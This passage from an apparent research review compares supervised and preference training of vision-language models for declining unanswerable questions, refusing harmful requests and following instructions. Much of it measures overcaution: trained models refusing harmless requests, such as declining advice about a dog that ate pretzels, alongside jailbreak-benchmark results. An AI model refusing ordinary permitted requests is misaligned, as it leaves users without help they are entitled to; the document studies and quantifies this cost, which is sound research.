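A test on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, gives better evidence for preference training than the main results. Song, Hu and colleagues took the models trained on Visual-Idk and repeated the ten-answer procedure to sort the new questions into known and unknown. They then tested the models on equal numbers of each, with examples in the prompt. SFT, CPO and ORPO correctly declined almost the same share of all questions (35.5%, 35.8% and 35.7%), but SFT correctly answered 24.0%, compared with 26.8% for CPO and 28.1% for ORPO. Because the two preference methods gave more correct answers with no fewer correct refusals, they did better on this test regardless of how much a developer values a refusal.

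The tests on data less like the training data are harder to interpret because they counted every refusal as correct, so a model that always replied "I don't know" would score 100%. On a set of unanswerable questions about blurred or obscured photos from VizWiz, the SFT model declined 95.6%, compared with 84.3% for the untrained model with a prompt and 82.8% for the DPO model. On PMC-VQA, a set of medical image questions, the CPO model declined 93.9%, though it may have been able to answer some of them.

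Song, Hu and colleagues also forced the ORPO model to produce the refusal phrase and measured how likely the model found it. For unknown questions, the average log-probability per token rose from −0.80 before training to −0.63 after. For known questions, it rose from −0.88 to −0.76. They take the remaining gap as proof that the model has learned the limits of its knowledge. But the phrase was already slightly more likely on unknown questions before training, and the rise on known questions was about 70% as large as the rise on unknown ones. Training seems mainly to have made the model more likely to decline in general, and slightly better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

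### Questions that no image could settle

*MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models refuse to answer when the image lacks the evidence. It contains 12,158 questions about 2,334 images. Some need context that the image doesn't give, such as why a group of elephants has gathered by the water. Others rest on a false premise, refer vaguely to "the thing", or ask for a subjective or philosophical judgement. To make the benchmark hard, Zhu and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer.

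The 28 models tested declined 21.3% of the questions on average. Larger models did only slightly better. Llama-3.2-90B declined the most, at 55.3%, while QVQ-72B, a model of similar size, declined the least, at 7.4%. For the five models tested on damaged images, adding visual noise generally lowered the refusal rate, even though the noise left less evidence for an answer.

A high score on MoHoBench isn't always desirable. About a third of the questions are subjective, such as whether a lone giraffe prompts reflection on humanity's search for belonging. A person who asks that probably wants a conversation, and a model can reply thoughtfully without claiming that the picture proves anything. If a question has a false premise, however, correcting it is clearly right.

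Zhu and colleagues then trained three models on 5,000 refusal pairs and 5,000 pairs from RLHF-V, which they added to prevent excessive refusal. Stronger models wrote the refusals and the attempted answers, and GPT-4o and o1 improved the refusals. On InternVL2.5-8B, the refusal rate rose from 13.1% to 95.7% with SFT and 96.9% with DPO. On the 2B version, it rose from 14.3% to 98.7% with SFT and 89.5% with DPO. In this study, DPO taught models to refuse about as well as SFT did.

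GPT-4o also scored DPO's refusals higher for their reasons, at 4.9 out of 10 on the 8B model and 6.8 on the 2B model, compared with 3.3 and 3.6 for SFT. Reasons matter because unexplained refusals can confuse or annoy users, as *Drawing the Line* (2024) points out. But the scores are hard to reconcile with the sample answers that Zhu and colleagues print. In one, the SFT model explains that a question assumes pepperoni and mushrooms on pizzas that have neither, and lists the toppings it can see. On their scale, scores of 1 to 3 are for refusals with no explanation, so an SFT average just above 3 is surprising. GPT-4o rated the SFT answers more helpful overall, at about 7, compared with 3.7 and 4.7 for DPO.

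Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DPO on images from one source and tested it on images from another. The model declined 99.9% of the unanswerable questions, but its score on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, fell from 50.9 to 17.0. The model may have begun to refuse or mishandle answerable questions, or the run may have failed. SimPO, another preference method, did not lower the score in the same setting.

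### Four kinds of training on the same questions

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*. They trained three models on 10,000 examples with SFT, DPO, ORPO and simple preference optimisation (SimPO), and compared the results on 900 MoHoBench questions. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers, with no reference model and no SFT term.

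Each model was also tested with an instruction to decline and explain why if the image did not contain enough evidence. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of questions the model declined without this instruction, then the percentage it declined with the instruction placed before the question.

| Training | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 / 40.9 | 26.6 / 65.4 | 34.7 / 65.0 |
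| SFT | 87.7 / 99.7 | 90.3 / 98.3 | 94.9 / 99.9 |
| DPO | 40.4 / 75.1 | 31.1 / 70.4 | 88.7 / 92.8 |
| ORPO | 83.9 / 99.1 | 87.3 / 96.7 | 94.2 / 99.6 |
| SimPO | 20.0 / 48.2 | 27.7 / 68.2 | 38.9 / 69.8 |

SFT and ORPO taught all three models to decline nearly everything, which is consistent with ORPO including the SFT loss. DPO had a large effect on Qwen and a small one on InternVL3-8B. The original refusal rates do not explain this difference, since DPO changed the refusal rate of the 2B model, which started lowest, more than that of the 8B model.

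The SFT rates are too high to be purely a success. Even if Qwen declined every question in the other three groups after SFT, it must have declined at least 85% of the subjective ones to reach 94.9% overall, up from 6% before training.

Many refusals also included an attempted answer. Suresh and colleagues flagged these mixed replies, which might say that the photo doesn't show who owns a dog and then name the man beside it. Without the instruction, mixed replies made up between 17% and 28% of the SFT models' output and reached 33.2% for ORPO on InternVL3-2B. DPO produced few of them on the InternVL models, where it also taught little refusal, but they made up 24.1% of its output on Qwen. The main differences between methods remained when Suresh and colleagues excluded mixed replies, but such replies may still give users the guesses that the training was meant to prevent.

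DPO results differ sharply between the two MoHoBench studies. Zhu and colleagues raised InternVL2.5-8B to 96.9% with DPO, while Suresh and colleagues raised the newer InternVL3-8B only to 31.1%. SimPO also did far better in the earlier study, reaching 83.0% on the 2B model and 99.6% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Some of the models and judges differed, but such a large gap suggests that the training settings matter as well as the model. SFT worked in both studies and on Visual-Idk, so it is more reliable than DPO or SimPO for a developer who needs the model to refuse at all.

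SFT is also faster. In the study by Suresh and colleagues, training Qwen took 1 hour 15 minutes with SFT and 3 hours 50 minutes with DPO. The DPO model declined fewer questions than the SFT model, although it might have kept more of its correct answers on answerable ones.

### Why a description request is a weak control

Suresh and colleagues checked for excessive refusal by asking each trained model to describe 176 test images. None of the models refused any of them. This shows that the models don't decline every request, but describing an image is very different from answering the questions in the training data. A model could learn to decline any question beginning with "Why" or "What is the purpose of" and still describe every photo.

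A better control would ask two similar questions about the same image, only one of which can be answered from it. For a photo of a bus that shows its number but not its driver, the questions might be "What number is on the bus?" and "What is the driver's name?" A model that declines both has learned to avoid a kind of question. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that their study lacks matched answerable questions.

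MoHoBench also tested the trained models on 650 MMMU questions and found changes between −2.2 and +0.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero. This is somewhat reassuring after the collapse that Zhu and colleagues reported for Qwen, but exam questions are also a poor match for everyday questions about a photo. Visual-Idk does include questions the model can answer, and there the model clearly gave fewer correct answers after SFT taught it to refuse. The MoHoBench models could easily have the same loss without either control detecting it.

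### What an instruction can do without training

The instruction about missing evidence raised the untrained models' refusal rates by 19 to 45 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether the instruction came before or after the question. InternVL3-8B's rate rose to 65.4%, more than twice what DPO achieved without the instruction. Qwen refused most often, at 79.9%, when the instruction came after the question, whereas both InternVL models refused more often when it came before.

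However, an instruction can raise refusals without making the model better at judging evidence. Suresh and colleagues also tried a general instruction to decline whatever "should not be answered", without mentioning the image, and refusals rose by 18 to 41 points. Even an instruction to refuse only harmful requests raised refusals by 13 points on InternVL3-2B, although all the questions were harmless.

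On Visual-Idk, which also tests known questions, the instruction and two examples raised the untrained 7B model's right refusals from 1.8% to 12.4% and the 13B model's from 4.3% to 19.8%. Correct answers fell by only 0.3 points in each case, but the loss may be larger for other models. *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that small text-only models with such an instruction often declined even when the supplied documents contained the answer. Without it, they answered almost everything, including questions that the documents could not settle.

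A developer should therefore start by instructing the model to decline questions it cannot answer, and test the instruction on matched answerable and unanswerable questions. If the model still guesses too often, SFT on a mixture of answers and refusals is the most dependable next step. Preference training is worth trying if the SFT model then declines questions it can answer. The developer should pair each of that model's wrongful refusals with a preferred correct answer, and each of its wrong guesses with a preferred refusal.

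## Refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones

SFT on about 3,000 safety examples can stop a VLM from answering most plainly harmful requests, provided the training also includes harmless requests. In the newest comparison, preference training after SFT made three models even safer and helped most against prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Its effect on refusals of harmless requests is less certain. Most safety tests contain only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would pass them.

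### Why adding images weakens refusals

Most VLMs start from a language model already trained to refuse harmful requests. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, measured how much of that training survives when the language model learns to use images. They asked language models and the VLMs built on them the same text-only questions. One test, XSTest, has 200 unsafe questions and 250 harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

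The language model Vicuna-7B answered 9.5% of the unsafe questions and 74.0% of the harmless ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the VLM built on it, answered 26.5% and 91.2%. Visual training had made the model more likely to answer both kinds of question.

Bad training data explains only part of this. A classifier flagged 247 harmful examples in LLaVA's data, and retraining without them lowered the share of unsafe questions the model answered from 26.5% to 22.5%, still far above Vicuna's 9.5%. Ordinary forgetting probably explains the rest, since the visual training data consists almost entirely of requests that the model should answer.

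Adding an image can make a model more likely to answer harmful questions unsafely. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 21.3% of harmful questions when given only the text, and to 40.1% when the accompanying images were included. An image can also change what a request means. For example, "Help me plan an event like this" is harmless with a photo of a street fair but harmful with a photo of a riot.

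Safety training therefore has to restore the lost refusals without bringing back Vicuna's refusals of a quarter of harmless questions. Checking this requires measuring both the share of harmful requests the model answers and the share of harmless requests it refuses.

### VLGuard: a small supervised dataset

Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, a dataset of 2,000 training images, about half of them harmful. GPT-4V wrote the instructions and answers. Each harmless image came with one harmless and one harmful instruction, and each harmful image came with one instruction and an answer explaining what was wrong with the image. This made about 3,000 examples.

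*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the general form of such training as a weighted sum,

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\sum_{\text{harmful}}\ell(x,\text{refusal})+(1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{harmless}}\ell(x,\text{answer}),$$

where $\ell$ is the SFT loss on one example and a larger $\alpha$ favours refusal. Zong and colleagues set the balance by the number of examples instead, adding 5,000 harmless ones from LLaVA's original training data. Fine-tuning the 7B model took less than an hour on two A100 processors. The table shows the percentage of each kind of request that the model answered.

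| Training data | Harmful instruction, harmless image | Harmful image | Unsafe text question | Harmless text question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 72.6 | 26.5 | 91.2 |
| VLGuard only | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 41.6 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 LLaVA examples | 0.9 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 80.8 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 text-only examples | 1.2 | 0.8 | 8.5 | 81.1 |

With the harmless examples included, the model did better than Vicuna on both kinds of text question. It also refused privacy-related requests when Zong and colleagues removed all the privacy examples from its training data. Three people compared its answers from before and after the training on 30 harmless requests and preferred the new ones 55% of the time, so the training did not visibly worsen ordinary answers.

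When trained without the harmless examples, the model refused more than half of the harmless text questions, yet its average score on general image benchmarks went from 61.4 to 61.6. A developer who checked only those benchmarks would have missed the unnecessary refusals.

Text-only safety data worked less well when requests included images. Zong and colleagues fine-tuned the model on an existing set of text refusals and the same 5,000 harmless examples. The model refused every request in a test of plainly worded harmful text instructions but still answered 85.1% of the harmful instructions that came with harmless images.

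### When refusal follows the wording

*Safety Mirage* (2025) argues that results like VLGuard's can be deceptive because safety SFT can tie refusal to surface patterns in the text rather than to the harm in the request. The model then looks safe on familiar tests but still answers some harmful requests and refuses harmless ones that share those patterns.

VLGuard allows this shortcut. When it pairs a harmless image with one acceptable instruction and one harmful one, a model can tell them apart by wording alone. The dataset was not designed to pair the same instruction with two images that call for different responses, so training on it does little to teach the model that an image can change the right response.

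The standard test for wrongful refusals of image questions is *MOSSBench* (2024), which contains 300 harmless requests paired with images. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) lists its three categories as exaggerated risk, negated harm and counterintuitive interpretation. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from Rong and colleagues, in which fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on VLGuard raised its refusals of these requests from 21.0% to 95.0%. The number of harmless examples in the training mixture may matter a great deal here, as it did for LLaVA, but the result makes "almost no cost" hard to accept as a general rule.

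Shayegani and colleagues did better by training on refusals and also on harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, with the original model's correct responses as the targets. Qwen3-VL-8B then refused at most 5.3% of harmless requests like those in training. Its refusals on MOSSBench still rose from 15.3% to 24.7%, so the tests closest to the training data greatly understated the side effect.

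They mainly studied whether refusals carry over to a different form of answer. Many VLMs can reply by marking a point or drawing a box on the image, which a robot or another program may then act on. On harmful requests from a benchmark called VLSU, five current models refused 62.9% on average when asked for text and 19.4% when asked for a point or box. Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate on box requests fell from 9.7% to 1.8% when refusals were added only in text form, and rose to 96.5% when they were added in both forms.

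Safety training carries over poorly from text questions to image questions, and from text answers to marks on an image. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a remedy that trains only a safety-related direction in the model's internal activations and leaves its parameters unchanged. For developers who fine-tune, it is safer if the safety data covers every kind of input and output the model will handle.

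Prompting a model to refuse harmful requests requires no training, but it can also make the model refuse harmless ones. Shayegani and colleagues instructed Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse dangerous requests and let it return placeholder coordinates when it did. Its refusal rate rose from 9.7% to 39.5% on harmful box requests in VLSU, and from 0% to 43.7% on harmless text questions.

Preference training doesn't automatically avoid the shortcut that *Safety Mirage* describes. DPO can lower its loss through wording alone, as the experiments with deleted images showed, so whether it does better than SFT depends on the preference pairs. *Safety Mirage* proposes machine unlearning, which is meant to remove harmful knowledge from the model instead of teaching it when to refuse.

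### SPA-VL: preference pairs on a large scale

*SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents 93,258 training pairs on harmful topics. Gemini wrote the questions, 12 VLMs answered them, and GPT-4V picked the better of two answers, judging harmlessness first and helpfulness second. On the paper's own test of 265 questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 44.2% before training and to none after either DPO on 30,000 pairs or PPO on 90,000.

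Most of the safety improvement from DPO came from the first 5,000 preference pairs. The unsafe rate was 26.0% after 1,000 pairs, 1.9% after 5,000 and 0.4% after 10,000. Further pairs mainly made the answers more useful. When both answers were safe, the DPO model beat GPT-4V 40.9% of the time after 10,000 pairs and 50.6% after 90,000.

In one published example, the models were given a photo of a dog that had eaten somebody's pretzels and asked what should be done to the dog. The earlier DPO and PPO models, trained with 30,000 pairs, both declined to give advice, and the PPO model added that mistreating animals is wrong. The DPO model trained with 90,000 pairs said to watch the dog for signs of illness. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how common such refusals were.

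Preference training also weakened other abilities. DPO on 30,000 pairs lowered the model's score on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the image, from 85.9 to 78.6, and its score on reading text in images from 46.1 to 43.1. PPO on the same number of pairs lowered the scores less, to 82.8 and 44.5. Zhang and colleagues describe general ability as not significantly reduced, which understates the 7-point drop on POPE.

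Preference pairs worked best when the chosen and rejected answers clearly differed. Zhang and colleagues ran DPO on about 10,000 pairs drawn from different groups of models and tested the results on MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests with images. When the answers came from only the three safest models, 9.7% of requests still succeeded, compared with 2.5% when the answers came from all 12 models. This supports the idea that models can learn something about harm from rejected answers, but it doesn't show whether DPO works better than SFT, because they did not fine-tune a model on the chosen answers alone.

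Comparing SPA-VL's results with VLGuard's can't settle the matter either. Both studies tested the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B on AdvBench, a list of harmful text instructions. The model complied with 6.5% of them in the VLGuard study and 98.1% in the SPA-VL study, so the prompts or the scoring must have differed a great deal.

### Safe RLHF-V: separate scores for help and harm

A single preference label combines judgements of helpfulness and safety. If one answer is more helpful and the other is safer, the annotator must decide which matters more, and the model never learns how that decision was made. Ji and colleagues therefore collected separate helpfulness and safety labels for each pair of answers. They trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness labels and a cost model $C$ on the safety labels. They also trained the cost model to score harmful answers above zero and safe answers below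 it.

Training then maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x,y)\le 0.$$

To solve this, Ji and colleagues turn the limit into a penalty whose weight $\lambda$ changes during training:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \big[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda J_C(\theta)\big],$$

where $J_R$ and $J_C$ are the average reward and cost of the model's answers. While the average cost is above zero, $\lambda$ rises and harm counts for more. Once the cost drops below zero, $\lambda$ falls and the model can pursue helpfulness again.

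Suppose a detailed answer has reward 3 and cost 1, and a cautious one has reward 2 and cost −1. If $\lambda$ is the weight on cost, their net scores are $3-\lambda$ and $2+\lambda$, so training favours the detailed answer when $\lambda$ is below 0.5 and the cautious one when it is above. In early runs, $\lambda$ could grow until the model collapsed, so Ji and colleagues capped it.

The penalty is weaker than the constraint it replaces, which applies to every answer. Because $\lambda$ is updated from the average cost alone, many very safe answers can offset a few harmful ones.

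GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original model's, where a score of 0.5 means no change. On its own test set, Safe RLHF-V brought LLaVA-1.5-7B to 0.579 for safety and 0.770 for helpfulness. Training on the safety labels alone raised safety further, to 0.793 with DPO and 0.957 with PPO, while DPO on the helpfulness labels alone lowered it to 0.235. Safe RLHF-V's advantage is therefore that it improves safety and helpfulness together, though it is not the safest option. With LLaVA-1.6-7B on MM-SafetyBench, for example, it scored 0.704 for helpfulness, compared with 0.431 for DPO on the safety labels.

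Harm was also harder to learn than helpfulness. With 5,000 pairs, the reward model picked the more helpful answer 82.2% of the time, while the cost model picked the safer one only 54.5%, little better than guessing. The cost model needed 15,000 pairs to reach 79.3%.

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Ji and colleagues compared their method with SFT on the same safe answers. Ji and colleagues did include an SFT loss on general instruction data during RLHF, to preserve the model's other abilities. The two studies show that preference training can make a VLM much safer, but not whether a few thousand good demonstrations would have done as well.

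### What preference training adds after SFT

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ContraSafe-VL*, come closest to answering that question. They built a dataset of 53,101 requests with images, 54% of them unsafe, and had nine VLMs answer each one. Two reward models scored the answers, one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness. For each request, they used the answer with the best combined score as the chosen response and a random one of the other eight as the rejected response.

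About 20,000 of the requests form 10,115 contrast pairs, in which the text is identical and only the image determines whether the request is safe. The model being trained therefore cannot infer the right response from the wording alone, as it could with VLGuard. An image-editing model made the second picture in each pair from the first, turning some safe scenes unsafe and some unsafe scenes safe. If all the edits had gone in one direction, the model being trained could have used traces of editing to recognise unsafe requests.

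Wu and colleagues first ran SFT on all the chosen answers, then applied preference training to the resulting model using one of five datasets. For their own dataset, they added mDPO's image term to the DPO loss, using the other image in the contrast pair as the rejected one. In the earlier example, this should make a helpful plan for the event more likely with the street fair image than with the riot image, and a refusal more likely with the riot image.

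The table shows the average score on eight safety benchmarks, over three runs with different random seeds. Higher is safer.

| Training | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 71.5 | 80.8 | 92.0 |
| SFT | 87.1 | 89.0 | 90.5 |
| SFT, then RLHF-V pairs | 87.2 | 89.4 | 90.2 |
| SFT, then MM-RLHF pairs | 95.5 | 93.9 | 93.0 |
| SFT, then SPA-VL pairs | 93.8 | 94.6 | 95.3 |
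| SFT, then Safe RLHF-V pairs | 93.7 | 96.1 | 94.8 |
| SFT, then ContraSafe-VL pairs | 96.9 | 96.9 | 96.4 |

The benefit of SFT depended on how safe the model already was. SFT raised the score of the oldest model, Qwen2-VL, by nearly 16 points but lowered Qwen3-VL's by 1.5, probably because Qwen3-VL already refused about as well as the models that wrote the answers and had little to learn from imitating them. Preference training raised all three models above their SFT scores, by 9.8, 8.0 and 5.8 points with the ContraSafe-VL pairs.

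The biggest gains were on JailbreaKV, a benchmark of prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals. Qwen2-VL scored 72.5 on it before training, 54.3 after SFT and 85.0 after preference training. InternVL3.5 went from 72.5 to 62.9 and then to 86.1. SFT had made both models safer on ordinary harmful requests but less safe against these prompts, the pattern *Safety Mirage* warns about. This happened even though the SFT data contained the contrast pairs. Preference training reversed the decline, including in runs that used MM-RLHF, SPA-VL and Safe RLHF-V pairs and had no image term.

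RLHF-V is a useful exception. Its pairs correct false descriptions and have little to do with harm, and training on them left the safety scores almost unchanged. Preference training does not make a model safer merely by running for longer with a different loss. (RLHF-V is also a small dataset, so that stage involved fewer updates.)

The contrast pairs and the image term seem to matter less than the paper suggests. On average, models scored only 0.8 to 1.4 points higher after the ContraSafe-VL stage than after training on the best of the other datasets. The advantage was clearer on VLSBench, where the danger is often in the image. Qwen2-VL scored 96.5 there with ContraSafe-VL and 92.4 with the next best dataset.

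These pairs worked surprisingly well, given that other models wrote all the answers. Pairs written by other models did little to remove false statements from descriptions. The difference may be because each model invents its own false objects, whereas different models comply with harmful requests in much the same way. After SFT, the model also gives refusals a reasonable probability, so DPO only has to shift the balance between two responses the model can already produce.

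The main comparison does not include a second round of SFT on the chosen answers, so part of the gain could come from extra training. That seems unlikely to explain most of the gain, because the first round of SFT lowered two of the three models' scores on JailbreaKV, and there is no obvious reason a second would raise them by more than 20 points.

A more closely matched comparison of the two methods exists for robot control, where the model outputs movements instead of text. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) compares SFT on selected safe runs with DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe runs that started from the same position and both completed the task. The best SFT model scored 88.0 for safety. DPO averaged 90.8 over three random seeds, with scores from 88.5 to 94.5, but scored 87.5 when the pairs were sampled in a simpler way. DPO may have a small advantage here, but the choice of pairs and the random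 seed each mattered about as much as the choice of method.

### Whether the harmless requests still get answers

All eight benchmarks in the ContraSafe-VL table contain only unsafe requests, so a high score could reflect either good judgement or general caution. Wu and colleagues report a better balance between safety and over-refusal. They had reason to expect this, because 46% of their training requests are safe, with a useful answer marked as preferred.

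Research on text-only models shows that preference training can increase or reduce over-refusal. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, DPO reduced wrongful refusals, and the model still refused every harmful request. But 94% to 95% of those refusals were of low quality, whereas after SFT the model had given refusals of high or medium quality to 32% to 45% of harmful prompts. DPO taught the model when to refuse but made the wording of its refusals worse, as one would expect from a method that only compares two answers.

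*CompassDPO* (2026), however, found that every safety-trained model it tested, including those trained with DPO, often refused harmless prompts chosen to be difficult. Preference training on other subjects can also weaken safety. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), models that SFT had taught to refuse harmful requests did so 7 to 9 percentage points less often after DPO on people's votes between chatbot answers. A developer who plans general preference training should therefore include safety pairs in it or repeat the safety tests afterwards.

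Over-refusal matters more when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful and the benchmark scores hold in use. Adding preference training to SFT would then prevent about 10 harmful answers from Qwen2-VL. If it also raised the rate of wrongful refusals by one percentage point, the model would refuse 99 more harmless requests. Refusing about 10 harmless requests to prevent one harmful answer is easier to accept when the answer could get someone killed than when it is a rude joke. The developer has to measure the wrongful refusal rate on a sample of real requests, before and after preference training, because MOSSBench's requests are meant to look suspicious and ordinary ones would trigger fewer refusals.

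## Following instructions, keeping a style and holding to a right answer

Using the same images, instructions and good answers, DPO and SFT equally improved how well a model followed explicit instructions on one benchmark, but DPO did clearly better on another. For open-ended questions, where a good answer is partly a matter of style, better SFT data brought the largest gain. DPO then helped most when the model could already write in the desired style. DPO also made a model much less likely to drop a right answer when the user objected, but that model almost never changed a wrong answer when corrected.

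### What a program can check and what needs a judge

If a user asks for a photo caption of 20 to 30 words in a sad tone, a program can count the words, but a person or another model has to judge the tone.

In *MM-IFEngine*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2025) combined both kinds of check in MM-IFEval, a benchmark of 400 questions. They wrote functions to check word limits and fixed formats, because exact counts are difficult even for GPT-4o. A language model judges simpler matters of content, such as whether the answer uses a synonym of a given word. For tone and role-play, the tested model answers once with the constraint and once without it, and the judge compares the two answers, which is easier than deciding whether a single caption is sad enough. On a sample of 162 constraints, automatic and human verdicts agreed 90.7% of the time.

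A model that fails to follow instructions doesn't always need more training. *MMMT-IF* (2024) tested models on long conversations about images, using only instructions that code could check. The models mainly had trouble finding the instructions scattered through the conversation, rather than obeying them. For this problem, repeating all the instructions in the latest prompt is worth trying before training.

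### The same good answers for SFT and DPO

Ding and colleagues also built a training set of about 23,000 images with instructions. Each instruction combined a task, such as writing a caption, with 3 to 12 constraints. A 78B model wrote the answers, and the researchers kept only those that met at least 80% of the constraints. These answers served as demonstrations for SFT and as the chosen answers for DPO.

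The rejected answers came from Qwen2-VL-7B, which received the same image and task with all the constraints removed from the prompt. In the caption example, the model would see only "Write a caption for this photo" and might reply with a cheerful paragraph of 80 words. Each pair therefore contrasts an answer that follows most of the constraints with one that follows them only by chance.

The table compares SFT and DPO from the same starting models. MIA-Bench, by Qian, Ye and colleagues (2025), has 400 images with layered instructions, and a model judges the responses. IFEval is text-only, and a program checks whether responses follow the instructions. The last column is the average over eight benchmarks of general visual questions.

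| Model and training | MM-IFEval | MIA-Bench | IFEval | Visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B, start | 39.7 | 83.3 | 50.7 | 58.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B, SFT | 49.2 | 86.5 | 56.3 | 59.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B, DPO | 49.3 | 90.0 | 69.1 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, start | 42.0 | 80.5 | 47.4 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, SFT | 52.3 | 87.7 | 52.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, DPO | 52.2 | 88.1 | 59.7 | 72.4 |

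In Ding and colleagues' experiments, DPO beat SFT on IFEval by 12.8 points with LLaVA-NeXT and 7.1 with Qwen2-VL. This is good evidence for DPO, since a program checked the answers and the instructions did not come from the pipeline that produced the training data. The two methods tied on the team's own benchmark, although the team writes that DPO significantly surpasses SFT.

They attribute DPO's lead to the rejected answers and to the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Both explanations are plausible. Qwen2-VL's score for reading text in images fell from 86.7 to 81.8 after SFT but stayed at 86.8 after DPO. The drop after SFT resembles the side effects of SFT that Song and colleagues found on visual question answering. The 80% threshold may also have hurt SFT. An answer that broke one of five constraints could still enter the training set, and SFT would teach the model to copy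 the error. DPO would cancel much of that error if the rejected answer broke the same constraint.

The two runs also differed in their settings. DPO used a learning rate 20 times lower than SFT and a batch size of 16 instead of 128, so it made eight times as many updates per pass through the data. Ding and colleagues do not report how SFT performed with a lower learning rate, which might have reduced its side effects.

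### How the rejected answers changed the result

Ding and colleagues tried three other ways of producing the rejected answers. They removed a third of the constraints, removed two-thirds, or kept every constraint and removed the image. The table gives the average over MM-IFEval, MIA-Bench and IFEval.

| Training | Qwen2-VL-7B | LLaVA-NeXT 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 64.2 | 64.0 |
| DPO, a third of the constraints removed | 65.8 | 67.3 |
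| DPO, two-thirds removed | 65.9 | 68.4 |
| DPO, all removed | 66.7 | 69.5 |
| DPO, image removed | 63.4 | 65.2 |

Removing all the constraints worked best, probably because it made the two answers differ most in whether they followed the instructions. Removing only the image worked worst and left Qwen2-VL slightly below SFT. A developer who wants a model to respect word limits should therefore use rejected answers that ignore those limits rather than ones that misread the photo.

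Still, on IFEval alone, DPO beat SFT even when the rejected answers were written without the image instead of without the constraints, by 2.1 points with Qwen2-VL and 8.5 with LLaVA-NeXT. Some of DPO's advantage therefore doesn't depend on removing the constraints.

Training on the pairs did little to help models follow instructions that depend on looking closely at an image. MM-IFEval includes 100 questions about visual details, such as which letters remain visible if half of a poster is covered. DPO raised Qwen2-VL's score on these questions from 40 to 43 and left LLaVA-NeXT's at 21. This fits the way the pairs were made, since a model can usually tell whether a caption is the right length without seeing the photo.

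*Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* (2026) built SFT and DPO datasets around instructions tied more closely to the image, and also reports that DPO consistently beat SFT. The DPO score rose from 64.4 with a third of the constraints removed to 68.8 with all of them removed, a larger effect than in the earlier study. More recently, *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) trained on 13,547 multimodal instructions with GRPO instead of DPO.

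An application can also use the program that checks instructions without training the model. For example, it can reject a caption that is too long and ask for another. Before training, Qwen2-VL followed every instruction in 42.4% of IFEval's prompts, compared with 46.8% after SFT and 55.2% after DPO. If three attempts at each prompt were independent, the untrained model would follow every instruction at least once about 81% of the time. The real figure would be lower because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same difficult instructions. Retries may still be better than training when a few seconds' delay doesn't matter.

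### Style lost in visual training

Questions about the right amount of detail or a natural tone are harder to settle, partly because visual training can make a model's answers worse. Many visual training sets contain answers of only a few words, and a model that imitates them may answer a request for advice just as briefly. *Visual Instruction Tuning with Polite Flamingo* (2023) dealt with this by training a model to rewrite raw annotations as polite responses, then using those responses for SFT.

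In *OmniAlign-V* (2025), Zhao, Ding and colleagues gave VLMs text-only questions to measure how much ability they had lost in visual training. On AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judges open-ended answers, Qwen2-7B scored 24.5 and the VLM built on it scored 3.9. InternLM2.5-7B's score fell from 27.6 to 4.2 after ordinary visual SFT.

*Multi-modal preference alignment remedies degradation of visual instruction tuning on language models* (Li and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal to use preference training for this. It compared SFT, rejection sampling, SteerLM and DPO on one small dataset. Rejection sampling means generating several answers and training on the best, and SteerLM trains a model on answers labelled with scores for qualities such as helpfulness. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) proposed restoring lost reasoning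 ability by merging models, which requires no further training.

Recovering the old language ability isn't enough to improve answers about images. Zhao and colleagues replaced the text-only examples in LLaVA-NeXT's training data with better ones. In one version, the win rate against GPT-3.5 on text questions rose from 31.7% to 75.2%, but the win rate on WildVision, a set of real users' questions about images, fell from 18.4% to 16.8%. To improve on image questions, the model needed good examples of answers about images.

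### What better demonstrations achieved, and what DPO added

OmniAlign-V supplies about 205,000 such examples, most written by GPT-4o. They include explanations, creative writing, analysis of charts and posters, and answers that must follow a stated format. Zhao and colleagues added them to LLaVA-NeXT's usual image data and repeated the SFT stage.

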